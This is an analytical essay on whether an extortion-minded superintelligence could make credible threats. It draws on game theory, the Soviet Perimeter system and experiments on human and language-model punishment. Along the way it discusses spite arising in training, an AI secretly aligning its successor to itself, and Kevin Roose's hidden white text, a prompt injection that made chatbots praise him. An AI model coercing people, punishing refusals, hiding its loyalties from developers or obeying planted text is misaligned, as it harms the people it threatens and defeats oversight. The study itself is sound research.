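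Some of this would matter less to the builders of an extortion system. Kahn's officials disliked a weapon aimed at their own population, whereas an extortion system would spare its builders if it worked as planned. It could also punish people one at a time, so a single mistake need not be a catastrophe. But its builders' safety would still depend on its ability to tell them apart from everyone else.

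### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Much of the public evidence comes from former officials, who contradict each other.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a largely automatic system for launching Russia's nuclear missiles, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who confirmed important details. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If equipment at the station then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would take off and, during a 30-minute flight, broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. A small team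 at the station would have to carry out some mechanical procedures, and machines would do the rest. In a test on 13 November 1984, one of these rockets relayed an order to a missile, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the rockets without anyone needing to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

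Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had looked into automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, set his testimony beside that of several officials who said that the automatic version had been deployed, and they leave open whether it ever became fully operational. The journalist Nicholas Thompson's account in *Wired*, as retold in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, leaves the last decision to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, perhaps a 25-year-old junior officer.

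In all of these versions, Soviet officials were unwilling to leave an automatic trigger running unattended in peacetime. They had good reason to be careful. Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack is one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war might start that are examined in a RAND report.

Perimeter could not have deterred the Americans while they did not know about it. In a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), Thompson contrasted it with the American aircraft kept in the air around the clock, which the United States disclosed to deter an attack. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a blog post quoting his article, gives two reasons for the Soviet secrecy. Officials feared that the Americans would work out how to disable the system, but two of Thompson's sources said the main reason was that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders.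 If those leaders knew that a counterstrike would follow even after their deaths, they would be less tempted to launch too early on a doubtful warning.

Secrecy of this kind would be useless to builders who want contributions.

### Whether the builders would mean it

Builders who want contributions also have a reason to bluff. Suppose they announce the rule and 60 of the 100 people pay. By the time the program is ready for the rule, the builders already have the money. Adding the rule would take work, might expose them to prosecution, and could go wrong and hurt them, so a builder who chose by the effects of his acts would leave it out. The builders therefore face the same problem that the system faced in the two-move game.

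The calculation changes if people can see whether the rule is there before they decide. Suppose each contribution is worth 10 to the builders and permanently installing the rule costs them 50. If 60 people will pay only after an inspector has confirmed the rule, installing it brings in 600 and costs 50. If nobody can check, the builders receive the same amount with or without the rule, and they save 50 by leaving it out. Reliable inspection would therefore make the threat more believable and give the builders a reason to install the rule.

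Some builders might install the rule anyway. The man in xkcd's strip has a grudge and wants the punishment for its own sake. Others might worry that one of their engineers would reveal that the rule was missing, although an engineer could just as easily report them to the police for installing it.

Builders who meant what they said would still have to make the rule hold in a system far more capable than they are. A superintelligence that had some other aim and could rewrite its own program would have a reason to delete the rule, or to satisfy it with a token penalty that its builders had not thought to exclude. The builders might do better to make punishment one of the things it values, so that it would have no reason to remove the rule. Schelling's sadists are similarly useful to their employer because they enjoy the work. But the builders would have to shape the system's values precisely,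 and training might instead produce values that nobody designed.

Doubt about whether the rule will work as intended makes people less willing to contribute. Let h be the chance that it works, and suppose that if it fails, the system leaves everyone alone. A person is better off contributing only if she thinks the chance that others will build the system is above 0.1/h. If h is 0.5, that threshold is 20%. If h is below 0.1, she should keep her money even if she is certain they will build it. The threshold is the same if the system harms everyone when the rule fails, because contributing would not protect her then either. In that case she would also have to consider the small chance that the builders could not finish without her money.

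Builders skilled enough to bring h close to 1 could probably make the system do almost anything else they wanted, so they would have to prefer a machine for hurting people to every other machine they could build. This adds to the respondent's doubt that people would ever settle on this design. If the builders lacked that skill, the system might well hurt them too.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell which sort of builders they were dealing with, or whether the rule existed at all. Publishing the program would not prove that the builders would run that version and leave it unchanged. If the system had learned its behaviour from data, there might be no single line of code that states the rule. The system might eventually be able to prove its own commitments, but people would have to decide before then whether to fund it.

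*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it unclear whether visible source code helps the threatener or the target. It also considers an AI that can predict people perfectly while they cannot see into it, and mentions an argument that this favours the people, because the AI can verify their commitment to refuse but they cannot verify its commitment to punish.

Proving that the rule was real would also expose the builders. Schelling mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing a surprise attack. The builders of an extortion system would need similar witnesses to convince people of the rule, and those witnesses would also be telling governments where to find the project. Kahn noted that many people regarded building a doomsday machine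 as the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking. Unless the builders were already too powerful to stop, the evidence that made their threat credible would give others both a reason and an opportunity to shut them down.

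## A disposition to punish that comes from training

A system might have learned to want to punish people who refuse to help, even if its builders never wrote a rule telling it to. If hurting a refuser is worth 3 to it in the two-move game, that outweighs the loss of 1 from punishing her, so it will punish her if she refuses. She can foresee this before she moves, so she compares −2 for helping with −20 for refusing, and helps. The system would punish her even if her refusal were long past, because it would not be trying to change anything she did.

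The threat fails if the system wants to hurt people regardless of what they do. Suppose that hurting anybody is worth 3 to it. If she helps, it gets 12 by punishing her and 10 by leaving her alone, so it punishes her. She then gets −22 by helping and −20 by refusing, so she refuses. A threat therefore needs a retributive preference, which is a desire to harm people because of something they did.

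People living earlier must also have some reason to expect the system to have this preference, and the system cannot have adopted it to influence them.

### Anger as a guarantee

Humans have retributive preferences, which economists explain by their value as a deterrent. Suppose a market trader sees a boy steal an apple worth 50 cents, and she will lose $20 in sales if she leaves her stall to chase him. If she thinks only of money, she lets him go, and boys who know this will steal from her every day. A trader with a violent temper chases him and loses the $20, but once the boys know about her temper they steal from somebody else, so she rarely has to chase anyone.

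Anger makes a person carry out threats that a calmer person would drop, and so makes those threats believable. Jack Hirshleifer made the general form of this argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed it in his book *Passions within Reason* (1988). The benefit depends on other people recognising the emotion, so Frank gave weight to signs of feeling that are hard to fake, such as facial expressions. Richard Nixon hoped to get the same benefit without being angry, an approach he called his Madman Theory in a remark quoted by Collins in *Emotions*.

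*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) recounts how the theory began in game theory and how psychologists now test it in experiments. One experiment, reported in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Proposers read a written threat and watched a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. They offered more to the angry face when the threat demanded 70% of the money, but the face made no difference when the threat demanded an equal split, which is easier to believe.

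The proposers saw the face before they made their offers. Someone deciding today whether to help build a superintelligence has no such evidence, because the system does not exist yet. Even once it exists, its anger might be hard to judge, since a language model can write furious sentences as easily as polite ones.

### Paying to punish strangers

*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) provides the best-known evidence that people punish without expecting to gain. Four players each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor lost 0.6. In some rounds, players could then see each other's contributions and pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

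A review by Sigmund (2007) describes an experiment with six rounds without punishment followed by six with it. The players changed groups between rounds and knew that they would never meet the same person twice. Someone who punished a free rider might turn him into a contributor, but only strangers in the free rider's later groups would benefit.

People punished anyway, and contributions rose. Sigmund reports that contributions quickly reached almost 100% of what players could give. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives lower human figures, with average contributions in the last round of 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free riders were the immediate cause of the punishment.

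This shows that an agent can punish past conduct at its own expense. But unlike the people in the basilisk story, the free riders were in the laboratory, knew the rules and could see that others might punish them. They could also behave better in the next round.

People also take revenge when it deters nobody. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), cite a review of psychological research by Jackson and colleagues. It found that people often say they took revenge to prevent further harm, but pay more attention to whether a punishment matches the offence when deciding how severe it should be. Vengefulness may have evolved because it deterred enemies, then spread to situations where it doesn't. Training could similarly give an AI a disposition to punish even when punishment deters nobody.

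### How an AI could become spiteful

Macé and colleagues wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. A vengeful agent is spiteful towards those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. They describe four ways training might favour such agents.

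Competition is the simplest way training could produce a disposition to punish. Suppose developers train several agents together and keep whichever scores highest. An agent that gives up 1 point to lower its closest rival's score by 3 is more likely to be kept. After enough rounds of selection, the remaining agents may value harming rivals for its own sake.

Training might also favour spite because other agents give way to an agent that they expect will fight. This requires the other agents to detect the spite. In the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection does not favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them.

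A system could also learn spite by imitating human demonstrators who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Or it could carry a habit that was useful in training into situations where it makes no sense. For example, agents that play a game repeatedly may settle on a rule of punishing any betrayal forever. If the rule works so well that nobody betrays anyone, the agents never have to apply it, and training never corrects its harshness. The excessive punishment would first appear after training, when somebody betrayed one of the agents.

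These are hypotheses, and Macé and colleagues are unsure how closely a system's eventual goals would follow from its training. They focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so a system that enjoyed punishing would want to keep that preference.

According to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk is currently studying how sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness arise in language models. A persona here is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learned from. Training that strengthens one trait may also strengthen the others. An experiment reported by Quanta Magazine (2025) is consistent with this. Researchers gave a model a small amount of further training on insecure computer code, and it became broadly malicious, although nothing in the code suggested that AI should enslave humans.

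Training can also produce preferences that developers did not intend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that language models had strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, many of which do not seem to come from developers' deliberate choices or any commercial motive. For example, the models avoided tedious work when they could. An aversion to tedium is very different from a desire for revenge, but it weakens the argument that a system will lack a preference merely because nobody meant to give it one.

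### Stories about hostile AI

Language models learn from internet text, including many stories about AI systems that turn on people, such as Roko's basilisk. If a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, they might help cause the behavior they describe.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the general idea by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most of the discussion of AI filtered out. The researchers added documents about AIs that misbehave in high-stakes situations to the third version's training text, and documents about AIs that behave well to the fourth's. These additions made up about 1% of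 the text.

They then put the models in 4,174 imagined situations and asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding being shut down. The extra documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect spread to those.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
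|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad AIs raised the rate by 6 percentage points in the situations the stories covered and not at all in others. The filter had a larger effect, but it removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile stories, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the hostile stories. Adding stories of good AIs had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the stories didn't cover.

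Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After this stage, the version trained on extra stories of bad AIs made fewer bad choices than the version trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such stories late in the original training instead, the increase in bad choices could last. The stories of good AIs kept their effect after the further training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on these stories made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

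The experiment suggests that writing about AI affects how models behave, but it provides little evidence that retelling the basilisk story would make a model vindictive. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each version only once. The questions concerned matters such as deception and the pursuit of power, and choosing between two written options is easier than acting over days or weeks. Developers could also use the same method to counter the threat by adding stories about forgiving machines.

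Other evidence suggests that current models seldom think in terms of grudges. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a story about an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. When asked why he acted as he did, people said he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version of the story. Gemma 4 12B, a language model from Google, gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. The study measured the motives a model attributes to other people, and a model might still act on a motive it seldom mentions.

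### Language models in punishment games

Researchers have run versions of the human punishment experiments with language models as players. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points of her own can accept the division or pay a fee of up to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The game is anonymous and lasts one round, so she gains nothing later by punishing.

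The four models, acting as observers, punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the fee rose. The models accepted an even split of 15 points each but punished often at 16 and 14, and more unequal splits changed this little. The fee also affected the models less than it affected people, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came closer to human behaviour than the other two. Asking the models to report their emotions before they decided made them punish more.

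Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found nearly the opposite in a game much like Fehr and Gächter's. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A member could pay 1 token to give another player 1 or to take 3 away. In the human experiment they based the game on, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. DeepSeek-V3, which had punished more often than people did in Liu and colleagues' game, here punished about once for every 20 rewards.

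The same model can therefore look vindictive in one game and lenient in another. Liu and colleagues' observers could only punish or accept, whereas the players in the second game had a friendlier way to influence each other. The observers in the main comparison were also required to report their feelings, and this requirement encouraged punishment. Neither study tests whether a model wants anything to happen outside the game, and the tokens are of no use to it. The results are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would want, but they show that language models can choose to punish at a stated cost with no prospect of gain.

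### From one system to its successor

An existing system could also make a demand on behalf of a later one. Suppose that in 2035 a system tells people that its successor, due in 2040, will punish anyone who does not help build it. Like human builders, the earlier system can speak to people while they are deciding whether to help, so if it wants the successor built, it has a causal reason to threaten them.

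A predecessor AI would be tempted to bluff about training its successor to punish, as the builders would. A vindictive predecessor would be more convincing, because it would want those who refused to comply to suffer in any case and so would have its own reason to pass on the disposition. People could watch how it treated those who crossed it, but would then have to judge whether its successor would behave the same way.

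A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that contains no mention of the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes picked up the obsession, and might begin an answer about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Another group found it in Google's Gemma 3.

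If a disposition to punish could spread like this, developers might train it into a successor without seeing it in the data. However, Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the two models started from different base models, and a superintelligence might well start from a new one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in open models to LoRA, a method of further training that adds a small set of adjustable numbers and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, training that adjusts all of a successor's numbers might not transmit traits this way. The results for OpenAI's models are harder to explain, because the company does not disclose how its training service works.

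A predecessor could also shape its successor deliberately. In one of Tice and colleagues' test questions, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI called Agent-4 tries to align Agent-5 to itself. The question measures which option a model picks in a hypothetical case, not whether it could carry out the disloyal one.

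Doubt about whether the successor will inherit the taste for punishing weakens the threat, just as doubt about a rule installed by builders does. In the example with 100 people, suppose someone thinks the successor has a 20% chance of inheriting the taste and will otherwise leave everyone alone. She should contribute only if she thinks the others are more than 50% likely to finish the successor.

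### The journalist and the chatbots

In 2024, some people thought they had seen a small version of the basilisk. On Valentine's Day 2023, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose talked for two hours with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose asked whether the backlash had made chatbots too boring.

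In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 30 August 2024), Kevin Roose wrote that for months after his original article, readers sent him screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile to him. Meta's Llama 3, released more than a year after the conversation, had answered a question about him with a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." According to the extract in Longreads, Roose thought the systems had learned to connect his name with the downfall of a prominent chatbot and so saw him as a threat. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared his situation to a real-life Roko's basilisk.

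The web developer Baldur Bjarnason rejected this reading. He argued that a language model produces plausible continuations of text, so the rant meant only that people on the internet often respond to Roose's name with dislike. He gave no count of such comments, but his explanation is simpler than one that assumes a grudge, and it also explains why a model with no connection to Microsoft was hostile.

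Roose's later experience is also evidence that the chatbots held no grudge against him. On the advice of AI experts, he added invisible white text to his website telling AI models to portray him favourably. As a test, he included a false claim that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that chatbots began to praise him within days and left out the negative coverage unless someone asked about it. Roose said he could not rule out coincidence, but if a few lines of hidden text did change the chatbots' attitude, they had no settled desire to see him suffer.

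Roose has since become a standard example. *AI Chatbots 'Whisper' Gossip About People to Each Other*, an article about a study of how chatbots might spread rumours among themselves, opens with his case. These accounts all describe unpleasant sentences about him, but none mentions a system trying to harm him further.

### Whom such a system would punish

Roose could not have avoided Sydney's hostility by obeying a demand, because nobody had made one. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Sydney also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, in retaliation for the agency's earlier reporting on it. This had nothing to do with refusing to help build Sydney. Even if these outbursts had come from a real taste for revenge, anyone who wanted to avoid it would have had to guess what would offend Sydney.

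A superintelligence disposed to punish would choose whom to punish by its own standards. If it learned its sense of justice from human writing, it might not be inclined to punish people who stayed out of AI research. Most people do not think it is wrong to refuse to fund a stranger's project, and they usually think it is unfair to punish someone for breaking an unannounced rule. Such a system might be more inclined to punish people who rushed to build a dangerous machine because they were afraid of it.

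The disposition might also be too strict for partial compliance to help. Liu and colleagues' models punished a split of 16 and 14 nearly as readily as much more unequal ones. A system that judged donors this way might treat someone who gave a tenth of her income just like someone who gave nothing, so the threat would give her no reason to give the tenth.

Teo had six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play a game like Fehr and Gächter's. With three of the models, players who contributed more received more punishment. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, each extra token contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Human players sometimes punish contributors as revenge for earlier punishment, but the models showed almost no sign of retaliating from one round to the next. Punishment also lowered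 contributions in the last round, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on the model.

Teo warns that the pattern of targets may not hold up, because it changed with the size of the model and the wording of the instructions. The models are also old and fairly small. But a threat gives no one a reason to help if helping is punished as much as refusing, and a learned disposition to punish doesn't guarantee that refusing will be punished more.

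The compliance condition shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence will be built, and a 5% chance that it will be disposed to punish if it is. Because she can imagine many standards it might apply, she thinks a system with that disposition has a 4% chance of punishing her for refusing to help and a 3% chance of punishing her for helping. Then p₁ is 0.002 and p₀ is 0.0015. If the punishment would be as bad as losing $10 million, helping reduces her expected loss by only $50.

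## Reputation and binding commitments after the system is built

Once the system exists, it can communicate with people who still have choices to make. It might want them to build it more data centres or to stop work on a rival. Punishing one person who refuses may then be worthwhile for the system if others see the punishment and comply. Whether they comply depends on what they infer from it, and early analysis of the standard model suggested that they would infer nothing.

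### The chain-store paradox

Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (a 1974 working paper, published in a journal in 1978) imagines a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few competitors, at a loss, to frighten off the rest.

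Backward induction gives a different answer. When the 20th competitor opens, the chain has no one left to deter, so it shares the market. The 20th competitor can foresee this and opens regardless of what happened in the other towns. Fighting the 19th would therefore deter no one, so the chain shares the market there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 competitors open unopposed.

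Selten did not think anyone would behave like this, and he called the mismatch between theory and plausible behaviour a paradox. He believed the limits of human reasoning explained it. The people a superintelligence threatens would have those limits even if it did not. If they never work back from the last town, and grow more afraid each time they see somebody punished, the system gains by punishing people.

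The argument also depends on everyone knowing which encounter is the last. Suppose instead that another encounter is always possible, and that people would never again obey a system that had let a refusal go unpunished. If the system gains 10 each time someone complies and loses 1 each time it punishes, it does better to punish a refusal as long as the chance of another encounter is always more than 1 in 11. Other outcomes are also stable. In one, everyone refuses and the system never punishes, and neither side has a reason to change.

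### How a slight doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the known last encounter but assumed that competitors see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. The table applies their model to an extortion system, using the earlier figures of 10 and 1.

| | Person's payoff | Calculating system | System that enjoys punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
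| She complies | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| She refuses and it leaves her alone | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| She refuses and it punishes her | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The system knows whether it is calculating or the kind that always punishes refusal, but the people it threatens do not. A calculating system can therefore punish early refusals to pass for the other kind. If it ever lets a refusal go unpunished, everyone knows that it is calculating, and Selten's argument applies from then on.

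Let b be what a person saves by refusing, as a fraction of the harm the punishment would do her. In the table, b is 0.5. Let r be her estimate of the chance that the system enjoys punishing. If n people, including her, have yet to face the system, she complies if r is above bⁿ and refuses if it is below. The next table shows what she faces if r is 0.1 and nobody has refused yet.

| People left, including her | Threshold bⁿ | Chance of punishment if she refuses | Her expected payoff from refusing |
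|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 100% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 80% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 40% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 |

Everyone complies until three people are left, and then the first of those three refuses. A calculating system punishes her one time in three. Including the 10% chance that the system enjoys punishing, her overall chance of being punished is 40%. Seeing her punished raises the next person's estimate that the system enjoys punishing from 0.1 to exactly 0.25, the threshold at which she is indifferent between complying and refusing. If a calculating system always punished at this point, her estimate would stay at 0.1 and she would refuse anyway. If it never punished, a punishment would prove that the system enjoyed punishing, both remaining people would comply, and a calculating system would therefore do better to punish.

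The last two people both refuse if they have seen the system let the first refusal pass. If it punished that refusal, the next person might comply or refuse. The last person refuses unless she has seen a second punishment, in which case she might also do either.

Very small doubts have almost the same effect, because halving r adds only about one person to those who refuse. If r is 1 in 1,000, Kreps and Wilson find that people comply whenever more than ten encounters remain. An extortion system with a million people still to threaten could get nearly all of them to comply and would rarely have to punish anyone.

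A harsher punishment also helps. It made no difference in the two-move game because the person was certain that the system would not punish her. If complying costs her $1,000 and the punishment is as bad as losing $1 million, b is 0.001. With only two people left, she complies unless she puts r below one in a million.

### Limits of the reputation model

This result assumes that people who doubt the system is calculating consider only one alternative, that it enjoys punishing refusals and leaves everybody else alone. If they thought it equally likely that the system enjoyed punishing those who gave in, the two fears would cancel out. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could make the model predict almost anything by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they noted that game theory offers no help in choosing it. The choice is especially hard when the system is a superintelligence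 that learned its tastes in training.

A reputation of this kind is also fragile, since one unpunished refusal destroys it. Kreps and Wilson admitted that they built their model this way, and thought that fragility makes reputation more powerful. If people knew that a system's records were fallible, its reputation might survive a lapse, because they could attribute the lapse to a mistake, but they would also fear its punishments less.

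Paul Milgrom, another economist, pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the threat can work even when every target knows the system is calculating and has no taste for cruelty, provided that each is unsure whether the others know it. Each target then expects the system to punish her in order to impress the others. To discount the threat, people would have to be sure that others also knew the system gained nothing from cruelty.

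Targets can have reputations as well. Kreps and Wilson analysed a single competitor that faces the chain repeatedly and might be the kind that opens a shop even when it expects a price war. Each side then tries to outlast the other, and both may take losses for a long time. With the payoffs above and r at 0.1, under their formula for continuous play, the target has the advantage only if the system thinks it more than 79% likely that she will never yield. The threshold is so high because the system has much more to gain by winning, relative to what it loses in each round of the fight.

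Someone who meets the system only once has little reason to build a reputation for refusing demands. A government or large company that expects repeated demands has more reason to do so, and might refuse the first one even if refusing leaves it worse off.

### Making an example of people who refused earlier

A model now supports the exception that TomR allowed for, in which a system punishes past conduct to influence later behaviour. The system could hurt people who refused to help before it existed, and so raise r among those who face its new demands. People living before the system exists could foresee this.

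However, the gain would usually be small. Suppose 1,000 people still have to face the system, b is 0.5 and r is 1 in 1,000. The first 991 comply without seeing anyone suffer. A display of cruelty could change the behaviour of at most the last nine. That change is worth no more than 90 to the system, so it would not punish more than 90 people for their past conduct.

Onlookers would also learn little from the display if they understood that a calculating system would stage it too whenever it gained more than it lost. They would be convinced if the system lost more than 90 by punishing, but only a system that enjoyed punishing would do that.

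Punishing present defiance gives people clearer evidence than punishing past omissions. They hear the demand, see who refuses, and can compare what happens to those who refuse and those who comply. If the system hurts somebody in 2041 for what she failed to do in 2025, onlookers have to guess which omission it is punishing. They also learn that it punishes people for breaking rules it had not yet announced, so someone who obeys today's demand could reasonably fear that the system will later invent another one and apply it to what she is doing now. That raises p₀, the chance that a person who complied will suffer anyway.

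Punishing past refusals might still set a better example than punishing new ones in two situations. In the first, the system cannot risk even one new refusal, perhaps because the first person to defy it could switch it off, so it would have to establish its reputation before making any demand. In the second, the new demand repeats the old one. If the system wants people to build its successor, hurting those who did not help to build the system itself shows others fairly plainly what it punishes.

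Even then, people alive today would have little to fear unless they were conspicuous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that such a system will be built, and expects it to punish 90 people chosen at random from the eight billion who did not help, sparing everyone who did. If the punishment would be as bad as losing $10 million, helping reduces her expected loss by about a tenth of a cent. If the system instead chose its 90 victims from 10,000 researchers who had publicly refused to work on it, each of them could reduce her expected loss by $900 by helping. Victims must be well known for their punishment to frighten others, so a causal threat about past conduct mainly affects a small group.

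### A system that no longer needs people

Reputation is useful to the system only while people's choices matter to it. If it runs its own factories and power stations and has no rivals, the 10 it gains from each person who complies shrinks towards zero.

Kreps and Wilson show that the threat can fail if the chain is too impatient. If the chain values each encounter at less than an eleventh of the one before, all the future compliance it could win is worth less than the 1 it loses by fighting now. A calculating chain then gives in to the first competitor, and competitors open unless they think the probability that it enjoys fighting is greater than b. A system that would soon stop needing people would be in much the same position, even if it was perfectly patient.

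A superintelligence might still want people not to interfere. But if it were powerful enough not to need their help, it could probably also keep them away from anything important, and then it would have no use for a threat. Its reputation might matter for longer among other AI systems. If it expected to bargain with them, it could hurt humans to show that it means what it says, though rivals of similar strength might see its treatment of helpless people as poor evidence of how it would act against them.

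The same change weakens the promise to spare those who comply. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, by Leskelä, discusses how far a record of kept promises can support trust between AI systems. If the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. An agent can also expect fewer future encounters as the stakes rise, because wiping out the others becomes possible. So even if an extortion system had spared obedient people for years, that would be evidence only of how it treats them while it still needs them.

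### Showing people the program

A system that could not rely on its reputation might try to bind itself. As with rewriting its own mind, a causal agent would do this only to influence people who had not yet decided. Leskelä, who wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compared ways that advanced AI systems might commit themselves. She defined commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself. She focused on commitments between AI systems and largely set aside commitments to humans, which are the ones that matter for an extortion system and are usually harder to make.

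The cleanest method in theory is to let the other side read one's source code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution of this kind to the prisoner's dilemma, called a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

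The same device could carry a threat. An extortion system might submit a program that spares a person if her program complies and punishes her if it does not. Like a rule fixed by builders, the program simply runs after a refusal, so a person who has read it does best to comply. (This supposes that she has not bound herself first.)

As with the builders' rule, she would have to check that the published program is the one that will run, that it punishes only refusals, and that nothing outside it can stop it. Tennenholtz's setting assumes all of this. Leskelä doubts that even AI systems could check one another this way in practice. Recent progress in AI has come mainly from training on ever larger tasks, and much less from understanding how intelligence works. If superintelligent systems are built the same way, they may be as messy and opaque as brains. Leskelä also mentions that humans may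 be better than AI systems at judging one another's honesty, since humans share an evolutionary history and systems trained in different ways do not.

A human reader would be at a further disadvantage because the system would understand itself far better than she did. If researchers found that some part of it became active whenever it considered a refusal, they would learn something about how it works, but they still could not predict what it would do if a particular engineer refused a particular demand. Leskelä similarly distinguishes interpreting an agent's decisions from being able to simulate it in a given bargain, and thinks simulation is especially unlikely when one side is much more capable and the two are adversaries.

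The system might rebuild itself in a simpler form that people could understand. Leskelä thought AI systems might do this to gain the trade that trust makes possible, in which case the earliest systems would be bad at making commitments but their successors would be good at it. But inspecting the rebuilt system would not reveal what it had done before the rebuild. It could have hidden a second machine with orders to cancel the punishments, or to punish everyone. Humans could ask another AI to look for such tricks, but they would then have to decide whether to believe that AI.

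### Arbitrators and go-betweens

Leskelä's second method takes advantage of that. Several AI systems that cannot read each other jointly build a much more capable one, whose only task is to judge whether their commitments are sincere. Because they all watch it being built, no single system can secretly bias it.

It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have a complete map of their connections, but they still cannot explain most of what the worm does. An arbitrator might therefore have to judge an AI's honesty largely from its origins, its record and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The computing power needed to do this might be worth more than all the bargains it made possible.

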